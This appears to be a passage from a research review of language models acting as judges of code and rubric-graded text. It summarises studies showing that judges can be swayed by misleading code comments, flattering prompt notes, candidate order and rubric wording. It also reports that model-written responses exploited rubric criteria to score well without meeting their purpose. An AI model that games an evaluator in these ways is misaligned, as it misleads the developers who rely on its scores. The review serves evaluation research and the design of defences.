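| None | 84.7% | 63.1% | |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% | 16.2 |
| Comment crediting an expert | 84.6% | 60.8% | 1.7 |
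| Random variable names | 87.3% | 55.4% | 4.3 |
| One unused function | 77.7% | 67.2% | 3.1 |
| Comment crediting a beginner | 79.6% | 71.0% | 5.6 |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 60.5% | 82.5% | 15.3 |

(The averages for "correct code" and for the expert comment follow from the study's full results; the paper prints the other four.)

The comment "correct code" made every judge more lenient in every language. Comments describing the wrong task made judges harsher in all but one case, and comments attributing the code to a beginner did so in 95% of cases. Random variable names usually made judges more lenient, even though such names make code harder for people to read. The unused function did not shift judgments in a consistent direction. The average shift varied little by programming language, from 7.4 points in C++ to 8.0 in Python.

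Comments describing the wrong task lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Python programs by 24 percentage points and raised its rejection of incorrect ones by 19 points. Its accuracy over both groups fell only from 73.9% to 71.5%, so a single accuracy figure would hide most of the effect. The separate figures are also net changes, because verdicts that flip in opposite directions within a group cancel out. The share of verdicts that flipped may well be higher.

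Larger models were not reliably more robust, though there is less support for concluding that they were worse. The wrong-task comments shifted accuracy by an average of 20.8 points for GPT-4o, 16.1 for GPT-4o-mini, 19.1 for Llama 3.1 70B and 11.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the 8B model's apparent advantage is a floor effect. It accepted only 12% of the correct Python programs without the comments, so its acceptance rate had little room to fall. The "correct code" comment affected the 8B model more than the 70B model.

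Moon and colleagues tested two of the changes further, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge Python code. Variable names of one random letter made the judge slightly harsher, but names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and its leniency increased as the names grew to 48 letters. Adding eight unused functions instead of one raised its acceptance of correct programs from 81.6% to 89.3% and cut its rejection of incorrect ones from 56.8% to 46.7%. The judge may favor longer code simply for its length, but the study can't separate the effect of length from that of apparent complexity.

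A judge's written reasoning doesn't always show that a comment in the code misled it. In one example, the judge reasoned soundly about an incorrect program with the comment "correct code", but still approved it. In another, it repeated a false description from a comment and used it as an argument against correct code.

As a remedy, Moon and colleagues had Gemini write test cases from the problem description and then reason through the program with those cases in mind. This cut the effect of wrong-task comments from between 11 and 13 points to about 3. The "correct code" comment still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8.1 points, almost as much as before. The remedy also lowered average accuracy on programs without superficial changes from 71.6% to 66.8%, because the judge rejected many more correct programs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) similarly reports that more elaborate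 prompts can make models criticise correct code more.

In this experiment, the judge had to invent each test input, predict the correct output and simulate the program itself, without running any code. To find the error in the revenue function, it would need to think of a list whose only fall comes at the end, and then notice that the loop stops too early. A judge that missed the error on first reading could easily miss it again.

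### Choosing between two programs

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of pairwise grading, in which the judge compares two candidates. It contains 5,352 pairs, each with one right and one wrong candidate, based on contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025.

- **Code generation (2,103 pairs).** The judge reads a problem and two programs. The right program passed every unit test for the problem, and the wrong one failed at least one. (A unit test runs code on a given input and compares the result with the expected output.)
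- **Code repair (2,409 pairs).** The judge also sees a faulty program and its error message, and chooses between two attempted repairs. Unit tests again supplied the labels.
- **Unit-test generation (840 pairs).** The candidates are themselves tests, each an input with a predicted output. Jiang and colleagues compared the predictions with the known correct outputs.

Strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the candidates, so many of the errors are subtle. Each of the 26 judges saw every pair twice, once in each order, and could not declare a tie. Guessing would give 50%. These are the accuracies of nine of the judges:

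| Judge | Kind | Generation | Repair | Unit tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General, reasoning | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | General, reasoning | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| QwQ-32B | General, reasoning | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | General, reasoning | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| RM-R1-32B | Judge-tuned, reasoning | 65.8 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 62.6 |
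| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General, no long reasoning | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus-14B | Judge-tuned, no long reasoning | 59.1 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 57.0 |
| Self-Taught-70B | Judge-tuned, no long reasoning | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 56.4 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | Tuned to judge code, scores only | 57.8 | 51.5 | 56.6 | 55.3 |

Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought and check it before answering, did far better than the other judges. Qwen3-8B, for example, beat Self-Taught-70B, a specially trained judge almost nine times its size. The long chain of thought may help because it gives a model room to trace a loop. Most judges did worst on unit tests, where they had to work out the correct output from the problem statement alone.

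The effect of judge training is clearer when models share a starting point. The reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 67.7% on the benchmark, while RM-R1-32B, a judge trained from it, averaged 62.6%. The 14B version fell from 64.7% to 63.1%. Nvidia trained AceReason-Nemotron from the same 14B model on mathematics and code, with no judge training, and it reached 73.9%. Jiang and colleagues suspect that judge-training data contain too little code. Prompts are another possible cause, because the team ran each judge-tuned model with its own official prompt and the general models with a common prompt that asks for a reference solution first.

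Jiang and colleagues also divide the pairs into easy, medium and hard. On hard code-generation pairs, even Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 62% right, and several judges scored below 50%. These scores are low partly because the benchmark counts a pair as hard when few of the leading judges got it right.

Swapping the order of the two candidates changed accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B favoured the second candidate on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B was more accurate in code generation when the right answer came first, but in code repair when it came second, so one fixed adjustment can't correct for its bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest bias. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code. QwQ-32B was right on 88% of pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 61% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's errors may be harder to spot, but that alone wouldn't explain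 why the ranking of the judges also changed from one source to another.

Presentation had a smaller effect in Jiang and colleagues' study than in Moon and colleagues'. Twelve judges averaged 71.4% on code generation when they saw each candidate's full response, 70.3% when they saw only the code with its comments, and 69.3% when the comments were removed. Jiang and colleagues recommend showing the full response, but the best format varied by judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse with the full response than with commented code, and Claude 4 Sonnet did best with uncommented code.

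The two studies are compatible because the comments in *CodeJudgeBench* come from models trying to solve the problem and are often honest explanations of the code, while Moon and colleagues added comments that were false or irrelevant. For a developer who can't trust the source of the code, deleting comments looks like a precaution with little downside. It lowers the judge's performance by about one point on average and would remove four of the six superficial changes, though not random names or unused functions.

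Jiang and colleagues also tried pointwise scores from 1 to 5 and found that the two candidates often tied. Qwen3-14B scored the correct program higher in 45.5% of pairs, the wrong one higher in 7.6%, and both the same in 46.9%. If ties were settled by a coin toss, pointwise scoring would be about 69% accurate, compared with 72% for pairwise grading. Pairwise grading therefore seems only modestly better for this model. The benchmark also gives pairwise grading an advantage it would lack in practice, because exactly one candidate in each pair is correct.

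### Notes about the candidates

Information outside the code can have an even larger effect. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, reused the *CodeJudgeBench* pairs and all three of its tasks, but left the programs alone and changed the judge's prompt. Of their twelve manipulations, one swaps the order of the candidates. The other eleven add a short note to the prompt, usually one that flatters the first candidate. Depending on the note, the first candidate is:

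- in line with an expert handbook
- the style that 90% of developers preferred
- the one with step-by-step reasoning
- richly formatted, with engaging trivia
- from a minority group
- focused on the final answer
- the work of a well-known model
- a refined revision of a draft
- the work of the judge's own model family
- confident in tone
- long and detailed

The table shows four of these notes on code generation, for two small open models. The figures are accuracies in per cent with the correct program shown first, then with it shown second.

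| Note about the first candidate | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, right one first | Right one second | Qwen3-4B, right one first | Right one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 44.3 | 67.5 | 75.4 |
| Confident tone | 92.6 | 8.4 | 76.4 | 66.9 |
| Refined revision | 86.9 | 16.8 | 76.7 | 65.5 |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78.1 | 23.9 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| Long and detailed | 30.4 | 72.1 | 57.6 | 80.2 |

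When the prompt included the note about a confident tone, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first program about 92% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. The note also made its verdicts more consistent. Across two runs with the same prompt, it gave the same verdict on 86.1% of code-generation pairs, up from 58.6% without a note. A developer who checked only for consistency would have preferred the biased prompt. The note about length made both judges less likely to choose the first program.

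These effects are large, but the judges are weak. Without any note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was right on only 52.6% of pairs, averaged over both orders. This is close to chance, so there was little real judgement for a note to disrupt. Qwen3-4B was better, at 71.5%. The confident-tone note moved its verdicts towards the first candidate but left that average almost unchanged. However, Qwen3-4B returned a usable verdict on only 44% of items, often because it reached its output limit first, and the accuracy figures exclude the rest.

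Zhao and colleagues also report results for a GPT model whose version they don't name, and conclude that leading commercial judges have the same weakness. They tested it only with the right program first, so a rise in accuracy could mean better judging or just a stronger bias towards the first program. More seriously, the gap between GPT's overall accuracy and Qwen3-4B's is the same in all twelve conditions (no note and each of the eleven notes). GPT is ahead by exactly 12.48 points in code generation, 8.50 in code repair and 19.03 in unit tests. Separate measurements of two models would almost never produce this pattern. Until someone explains it, the GPT figures shouldn't count as evidence, and the study's findings cover only the two Qwen models.

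### Running the code instead

Running a program removes the need to guess what it does. A single run of the revenue function on 120, 150 and 135 shows that it is wrong, regardless of its name or comments. *CodeJudgeBench* itself relies on unit tests for its labels. Jiang and colleagues defend judging code without running it on the grounds that maintaining the environments programs need becomes expensive at scale.

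However, tests only check the cases they cover. For example, the revenue function passes tests on 120, 150, 165 and on 120, 110, 135 despite its error. Benchmark labels have the same limitation, because *CodeJudgeBench* labels a program "right" if it passed the available tests. If a judge noticed a fault that the tests missed, the benchmark would mark the judge wrong.

Someone also has to supply the expected outputs. Language models score low on unit-test generation, so having one write these outputs brings back some of the original difficulty. Many contributions to real software lack a precise statement of what the output should be.

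Other qualities don't show up in the output. The revenue function with random variable names would pass the same tests as the readable version, but a colleague would struggle to maintain it. Ordinary tests can also miss security faults. A function that pastes a customer's name straight into a database command works for every normal name, but it lets an attacker type in a command of their own. A test would catch this only if its author had thought of the attack. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a survey of the field, lists judges that grade clarity, usefulness and efficiency as well as correctness. Clarity and usefulness are hard to grade without some kind of reader.

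This suggests running the tests and giving the judge the results. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) already does this, using GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to assess how agents check their own code. Each judge receives the agent's log with its execution feedback, the submitted and reference programs, and the benchmark results. The instructions require the judge to distinguish tests the agent ran from tests it only planned. This design makes sense, but it doesn't measure how much the execution results improve the verdicts.

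Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Solver to System*, measured the effect of execution. They used 32 Python programs that simulate physical processes such as the spread of heat, and made a faulty version of each, for example by flipping a plus or minus sign. The faulty programs still run, so the absence of an error message doesn't show that a program is correct. Each program appeared in four forms: with its original comments, without comments, with comments from a simulation of a different kind of process, and with meaningless names.

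Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash first judged from the text whether each program was physically valid. They could then take up to six actions, such as altering and running the simulation or analysing its output, before revising the verdict. Running the code made both models more accurate at both reasoning settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 9.3 percentage points with reasoning off. Gemini 3.7 Flash, with a large allowance for reasoning, was already right 93% of the time from the text alone and gained only 1.9 points.

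Execution didn't always overcome misleading comments. With comments from the wrong kind of simulation, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning accepted only 25% of the valid programs, even after running them. Moon and colleagues found errors in the same direction with comments describing the wrong task. With reasoning on, the model made better use of the execution results. It rated a faulty program above its valid counterpart in 15% of cases before execution and 6% after, compared with 12% and 13% without reasoning.

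Gemini 3.7 Flash was largely robust to the changes in names and comments, and execution never turned one of its correct verdicts into a wrong one. This is the best evidence so far that a judge released in 2026 can resist superficial cues in code, so the effects measured on 2024 models may be smaller in newer ones. But the evidence covers only one recent model and 32 textbook-style programs, and Berman and colleagues didn't test comments such as "correct code" or notes praising the author.

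Judges that correctly rejected a faulty program also didn't always explain the fault correctly. Berman and colleagues used another language model to check the explanations for the faulty programs that each judge had caught. Even with a large allowance for reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash made false claims about the code in 21% of its explanations and missed every real defect in 31%. It often detected wrong numbers when it ran the simulation, but attributed them to the wrong line. Gemini 3.7 Flash identified at least one real defect in every explanation and made false claims in 3 to 5% of them. These errors matter little if the judge only has to accept or reject a program, but an agent that uses a wrong explanation to repair the code could change a correct line.

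## How pass criteria and rubrics shape the verdict

A judge can misread the criteria just as it can misread the candidate, because both are text in the same prompt. The pass criterion in the revenue example is "Is every statement about revenue supported by the table?" Even a judge that reads the table perfectly will pass a summary with one true statement and one false one if it overlooks "every", and will fail a summary for an unsupported remark about staff numbers if it overlooks "about revenue".

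### Score levels and separate requirements

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. With a holistic rubric, the evaluator makes one overall judgement. With an analytic rubric, it gives separate scores for dimensions such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric breaks quality down into yes-or-no propositions.

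A score-level rubric, the kind that describes what earns each score, might look like this for summaries of the revenue table:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 3 | The summary is accurate and names the quarter with the highest revenue. |
| 2 | The summary is accurate but doesn't name that quarter. |
| 1 | The summary is inaccurate and doesn't name that quarter. |

The judge has to pick the description that fits best. But a summary that names the right quarter and gets another figure wrong fits none of the descriptions in this rubric, so judges have to improvise and may do so differently.

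A list of requirements leaves no such gap, because the judge gives a separate verdict on each item:

- A: Every statement about revenue agrees with the table (weight 0.5).
- B: The summary names the quarter with the highest revenue (weight 0.3).
- C: The summary is one sentence long (weight 0.2).

However, someone now has to decide how to turn three verdicts into one result.

### Combining the verdicts

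The usual method is a weighted sum. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, write it in a form equivalent to

Score = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ / Σ (positive pᵢ)

where vᵢ is 1 if the judge finds that the candidate meets criterion i and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the number of points for that criterion. A developer can penalise something harmful by giving it negative points, which count in the upper sum but not in the lower one. With the weights above, the lower sum is 1.

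The stricter rule is to pass a candidate only if it meets every requirement. The table compares the two rules on a correct summary, "Revenue peaked at 150 in Q2 and then fell to 135", and on a copy that gives the last figure as 125.

| Last figure in the summary | Judge's error | Weighted sum | All must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 (correct) | None | 1.0 | Pass |
| 135 (correct) | Wrongly fails A | 0.5 | Fail |
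| 135 (correct) | Wrongly fails B | 0.7 | Fail |
| 135 (correct) | Wrongly fails C | 0.8 | Fail |
| 125 (wrong) | None | 0.5 | Fail |
| 125 (wrong) | Wrongly passes A | 1.0 | Pass |
| 125 (wrong) | Wrongly fails C | 0.3 | Fail |

In a weighted sum, one wrong verdict moves the score by the weight of that requirement. Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the score. With a threshold of 0.75, the correct summary would still pass if the judge miscounted its sentences, but it would fail if the judge made a mistake on A or B.

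When a candidate must pass every requirement, a good one fails if the judge wrongly marks even a trivial requirement as unmet. This is more likely with longer lists. If a judge is right about each requirement 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a faultless candidate passes all of three requirements 73% of the time (0.9³) and all of ten only 35% of the time. Its weighted score would average 0.9 in both cases. Real errors are probably not independent, since a judge that misreads the Q2 figure could get both A and B wrong.

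The weighted sum has a different weakness. It lets a candidate make up for a false statement with minor strengths. The summary with the wrong figure still earns 0.5 for naming the best quarter and being short. Dhole and colleagues also object that the formula treats requirements as independent, so it can't express a conditional rule, such as one about antibiotics that applies only to patients with a penicillin allergy. A simple compromise for the revenue summary would be to make A compulsory and use the weights only for B and C.

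### How often judges get a single requirement right

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can tell if a response meets a single requirement. Each of its 3,486 items contains an instruction, a response and one requirement. The requirements come from existing benchmarks, where people had written or checked them. Nine open models wrote the responses, so the failures are real.

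Pan and colleagues used other language models to label the items, in three steps:

1. Four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) checked the whole list of requirements for each response in a single pass. The team dropped every requirement on which all four agreed.
2. The same judges checked each remaining requirement separately. The 2,034 items on which they now agreed became the Easy set, with their shared verdict as the label.
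3. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the judges' arguments about the rest. The 1,452 items on which these two agreed became the Hard set, and the team discarded the others.

Two people then labelled a random sample of 160 items and agreed with the benchmark on 85% of them (kappa 0.70).

The next table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on requirements that were met and its accuracy on requirements that were not, so guessing gives 50%.

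| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.2 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 63.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | not tested | 79.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0 |
| o3 | not tested | 84.8 |

These figures don't show how often judges fail in everyday use, because Pan and colleagues removed the requirements on which four judges agreed. The selection also affects the ranking. At least one of the four filtering judges must contradict the label on each Hard item, because they never all agreed on one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four, which probably explains part of its low score. The model o3, which ranked first on the Hard items, had helped write their labels.

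Gemini 3 Pro is a better guide to what recent judges can do, since it wasn't used in the labelling. Its 83% is already close to the rate at which people agreed with the labels, so the Hard set probably can't measure much improvement beyond it.

Pan and colleagues also sorted the requirements into 13 types and reported plain accuracy by type for four judges:

| Type of requirement | GPT-4o | Qwen3-235B | o3-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
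|---|---|---|---|---|
| All form requirements | 67.0 | 77.6 | 87.3 | 87.5 |
| Form: ordering | 61.3 | 80.0 | 89.3 | 94.7 |
| Form: format structure | 66.8 | 75.9 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| Topic scope | 72.9 | 72.9 | 78.4 | 83.5 |
| General quality | 72.5 | 74.8 | 75.2 | 83.2 |
| Role or persona | 72.0 | 71.1 | 77.6 | 81.6 |
| All requirements | 71.2 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 86.2 |

An ordering requirement might be that a list runs from the oldest publication to the newest, and a format requirement might be that the text is written as a video script. GPT-4o did badly on both. But its 61.3% on ordering reflects a weakness of that model, because o3-mini and gpt-oss-120b did better on ordering than on any other type of requirement.

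Pan and colleagues call format structure consistently difficult and suggest checking it with rules instead. All four judges did worse on it than on form requirements in general, but o3-mini still did better on it than on the average requirement. The vaguer types caused more widespread trouble. Every judge except GPT-4o did worse on topic scope, general quality and persona than on the average requirement. A requirement such as "Does each sentence convey a clear, understandable meaning?" has no definite line between passing and failing, so a careful judge can still disagree with the label.

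Judges were also more accurate when they checked one requirement at a time. With written reasoning, GPT-4.1 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.2% this way and 70.4% when it checked the whole list at once. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 77.4% and 69.9%. The way the benchmark was built probably exaggerates this advantage. It includes only items on which judges disagreed when they read whole lists, and its Easy labels are the verdicts that four judges, including GPT-4.1, gave when they read requirements one at a time. On the Hard items, the advantage shrinks to about 4 points for GPT-4.1 and 5 for Qwen2.5-32B. A developer would have to weigh that gain against the cost of a separate call for each requirement.

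Separate checks with reasoning also made judges' scores more similar. GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 scored the same set of responses from a small model. When they read whole lists of checks and gave no reasons, the benchmark scores ranged from 55% to 80%. With separate, reasoned checks, the range narrowed to 62–74%, which is still wide enough for the choice of judge to change a comparison between two models.

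### Who writes the requirements

A judge can read every requirement correctly and still choose the wrong response if the requirements don't capture what makes a response better. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much the judge's choice depends on who writes the requirements. They selected 1,147 difficult pairs of responses from existing preference data. In some pairs, the worse response is at least 1.5 times as long as the better one or has neater formatting.

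Two annotators independently wrote two to ten yes-or-no requirements for each instruction without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Judges then chose between two responses with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the human-written one. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which they chose the response that people preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Human minus own |
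|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

(The paper prints a gap of 27.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, but its own accuracies give 28.3.)

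Two judges scored well below 50% without a rubric, which can happen because in many pairs the worse response looks better. Every judge did better with a rubric it wrote itself, and in most cases a human-written rubric added about 27 points more.

In one instruction that shows where the difference comes from, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to say that information is missing and ask for it. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic instead, so it rewards a response that assumes a rate of 3% and penalises one that asks for the rate.

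Zhang and colleagues compared generated rubrics with human-written ones item by item. The five generation methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human requirements, and 54% to 76% of the requirements they generated matched no human one. The method with the highest recovery rate starts from general criteria written by people.

Generating more requirements didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32. In contrast, two randomly chosen human requirements were enough to bring Gemini 3 Flash to 75.4%.

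This is strong evidence that current models are poor at deciding what to check, at least on deliberately misleading pairs. It is much weaker evidence of how well they read criteria. A human rubric gives the judge new information as well as instructions, because someone has already noticed that the interest rate is missing, so the 27-point gain can't be treated as a measure of reading ability. Similarly, 85% accuracy on pairs doesn't mean that a judge gets 85% of requirements right, since errors on single requirements can cancel out or leave the choice unchanged.

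Some of the remaining errors come from misapplied criteria. In one case, the rubric required a complete code replacement. The judge noted that response B lacked one but chose it for its better explanation. In another, the rubric required both a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. The judge noted that both responses failed the quarterback requirement but chose the one that met four of the five requirements. When both responses met every requirement, a judge invented an extra criterion to break the tie.

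In these cases, the judge had read the requirements but combined the verdicts by its own rule. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking compulsory requirements or giving explicit weights. A developer could go further and have the judge return only the separate verdicts, then apply the rule with ordinary software. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often each kind of failure occurred, so it's unclear how much this would help.

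### Predicting the verdict from the rubric alone

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) asked whether the text of a requirement could predict the judge's verdict. They used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which clinicians wrote specific requirements. Four models answered, and a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether each answer met each requirement. Bagaria and colleagues then trained a classifier on 80% of the data to predict the judge's verdict from the requirement alone, and tested it on the rest.

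| Model that wrote the answers | Classifier's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.80 |
| LLaMA | 0.82 |
| MedGemma | 0.87 |
| MedLLaMA | 0.88 |

Always predicting the more common verdict would give 0.50. The classifier also beat chance on ResearchRubrics, a smaller set of research questions, so the effect extends beyond medicine. Requirements the judge marked as unmet were longer on average and more often contained words such as "not" and "fails".

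This needn't be a fault in the judge, because some requirements are harder to meet than others, and even a perfect judge would fail answers on the hard ones more often. A teacher can similarly guess which exam questions most students will get wrong without reading any answers. Bagaria and colleagues say they don't establish causality and accept that differences in difficulty could produce the association. They argue that dataset-specific confounding alone is unlikely to explain it, because the classifier never sees the answer. But a classifier could learn difficulty from the requirements themselves, so this argument doesn't rule difficulty out.

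For that reason, they added two tests that measure the judge more directly. In the first, a model wrote one answer to meet a requirement and another to violate it. The judge got both right in 186 of 493 pairs (37.7%), only somewhat better than the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each answer. It gave the same verdict to both answers in 219 pairs and reversed the two verdicts in 88.

The second test kept the answer and reversed the requirement. The judge changed its verdict as expected in 16.8% of cases with Gemma's answers and 32.2% with LLaMA's. In most of the failures, the judge found that the answer met neither the original requirement nor its reverse, which happened with 82.4% of Gemma's answers.

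Some of these verdicts may be correct. For example, an answer that never mentions a medicine fails both "recommends the medicine" and "advises against the medicine". Bagaria and colleagues inspected the reversed requirements by hand, but an answer still might not meet exactly one of the two. The test with two answers is therefore better evidence that the judge often failed to apply the requirement.

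Both tests used Qwen2.5-7B, a weak judge. It scored only 65.2% on Pan and colleagues' Easy items, where larger models reached about 90%, so the results could be quite different for a current judge.

### Rewording a rubric

If a judge reads criteria correctly, paraphrasing them should not change its scores. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats a judge and its rubric as one measuring instrument, so the same model with two rubrics counts as two evaluators. The paper compares rubrics from six automatic methods, including its own, which derives general criteria from human preferences.

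To test the effect of wording, the researchers generated five paraphrases of each criterion and had DeepSeek-V3 score the same 500 pairs of responses under every paraphrase. They measured how closely the results agreed using Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and equals 1 when two rankings are identical.

| Source of the rubric | Correlation between paraphrases | Accuracy in predicting human preferences |
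|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric | 0.37 | 68.7% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.54 | 67.5% |
| AutoRule | 0.59 | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 0.59 | 68.1% |
| PReMISE, as first derived | 0.60 | 65.0% |
| AgentEval | 0.70 | 68.2% |

None of these correlations is close to 1, so wording clearly mattered, though part of the disagreement may be random. When the judge evaluated each pair five times under the same rubric, at least one verdict differed from the majority on 14–38% of pairs, depending on the rubric.

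The rubric from Auto-Rubric was the least stable under paraphrase but predicted human preferences slightly better than the others. Its criteria apply to only 3% of prompts on average, compared with 82% for AgentEval's four broad criteria. A criterion that rarely applies gives the judge little to rank, which could explain why the scores correlated poorly under paraphrase. Good accuracy with one wording does not guarantee that scores will stay similar when the rubric is reworded.

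Roy and colleagues also found that responses could exploit the wording of criteria. A model wrote responses designed to score at least 7 out of 10 on a criterion while violating its purpose. For the PReMISE rubrics, 46.4% of these attempts succeeded, according to a second model that checked them. Revising the criteria, for example by adding clauses on what not to reward, cut this to 36.0% with almost no loss of agreement between judges. When the second model reported an exploit, a majority of three human annotators agreed 72.7% of the time.

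### Turning criteria into code

One response to this instability is to train a judge on varied rubric wording. Dhole and colleagues instead remove the judge. A language model translates each criterion into a Python function once, and the function then scores every response without using a model again. It always gives the same text the same score, and anyone can inspect its rules.

One of their criteria is cogency, which asks whether an argument's premises support its conclusion. GPT-5.5 turned it into a function with these rules:

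| Check | Points |
|---|---|
| The argument has at least 40 words | +1 |
| It contains a sign of a conclusion, such as "therefore" or "should" | +2, otherwise −2 |
| It contains signs of premises, such as "because" or "study" | +2 for two or more, +1 for one, −1.5 for none |
| It contains linking expressions, such as "thus" or "leads to" | +2 for two or more, +1 for one |
| It contains a sign of evidence, such as "for example" | +1 |
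| It contains a sign of contrast, such as "however" | +1 |
| It repeats at least 35% of the question's main words | +1, otherwise −2 |
| It repeats "because" in one sentence and has a small vocabulary | −2 |

The function then limits the total to between 0 and 10.

If the question is "Should schools ban phones?", this nonsensical answer scores 9, losing only the point for length: "Schools should ban phones because bananas are yellow. For example, one study says bananas are yellow. However, some bananas are green, and therefore schools should ban phones." A sensible answer scores 1.5 if it contains none of the expected premise or linking words, as in "Schools should ban phones: they interrupt teaching, and marks rose where headteachers banned them."

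The code also searches for strings of letters rather than whole words, so "season" counts as a premise marker because it contains "as" and as a conclusion marker because it contains "so".

Even so, such rules predicted human preferences surprisingly well on one of the three benchmarks. ArgQuality contains arguments, and HelpSteer contains general assistant responses. For HealthBench, the task was to prefer a doctor's answer to a model's answer written for the wrong requirements. Three models each wrote three versions of the code, some with access to language-processing tools. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response scored higher.

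| Method | HealthBench | ArgQuality | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 judging directly, without a rubric | 64 | 90 | 79 |
| Qwen3-30B applying the criteria as text | 52 | 76 | 62 |
| Best of the nine code versions | 53 | 91 | 75 |
| Worst of the nine code versions | 40 | 67 | 58 |

The fastest set of code versions took an average of 0.009 seconds per comparison, against 1.7 seconds for Qwen3-30B. The best-of-nine row overstates the accuracy a developer could expect, because they wouldn't know in advance which version to pick. The version that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote with tools reached 91% on ArgQuality but only 42% on HealthBench. Neither the code nor Qwen3-30B did much better than chance on HealthBench, where both used five general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, rather than the clinicians' requirements for each case.

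The comparison with Qwen3-30B is also uneven because that judge could only answer yes or no to each criterion, which produces many ties, while the code could award fractions of a point. When Dhole and colleagues let another judge, Qwen3-14B, score each criterion from 1 to 10, its accuracy on ArgQuality rose from 65% to 90%, about the same as the best code. ArgQuality has only 94 test pairs, so the margin of error is several percentage points.

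The banana argument shows the main limitation of this code, which is that it can't check whether one statement is a good reason for another. Dhole and colleagues warn that a model trained against such a function could learn to trigger its checks without writing better responses, and that rigid rules can miss valid answers phrased in unexpected ways. The code can also contain ordinary mistakes. For example, one function declares a maximum score of 20, but its parts add up to 19.

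Code is much better suited than a judge to criteria about form. A program can count sentences, test whether a list of dates is in order or check that a JSON record is valid, and confident prose won't sway it. For the revenue summary, a developer could use code to check the length (C) and have a judge decide whether every statement agrees with the table (A) and whether the summary names the best quarter (B). The program could then apply the weights, or the rule that A is compulsory, so the judge couldn't let a better explanation make up for a false figure.

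## How GLIDER was trained on tables, code and rubrics

Patronus AI presented GLIDER, a small open judge with 3.8 billion parameters, in December 2024. Its developers, Deshpande and colleagues, deliberately kept criteria and rubrics that contained tables in the training data, partly because they believed that two earlier open judges, Prometheus 2 and Flow Judge, were not robust to such material. All three judges are old by the standards of 2026, but GLIDER's training is described in enough detail to examine whether the tables helped.

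### The inputs of two earlier judges

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, write pointwise grading as a function:

(i, r, a, e) → (v, s)

Here i is an instruction, r is the candidate response to it, a is a reference answer, and e is the criterion with a description of each score from 1 to 5. The judge returns written feedback v, then a score s. In the pairwise version, e contains only the criterion.

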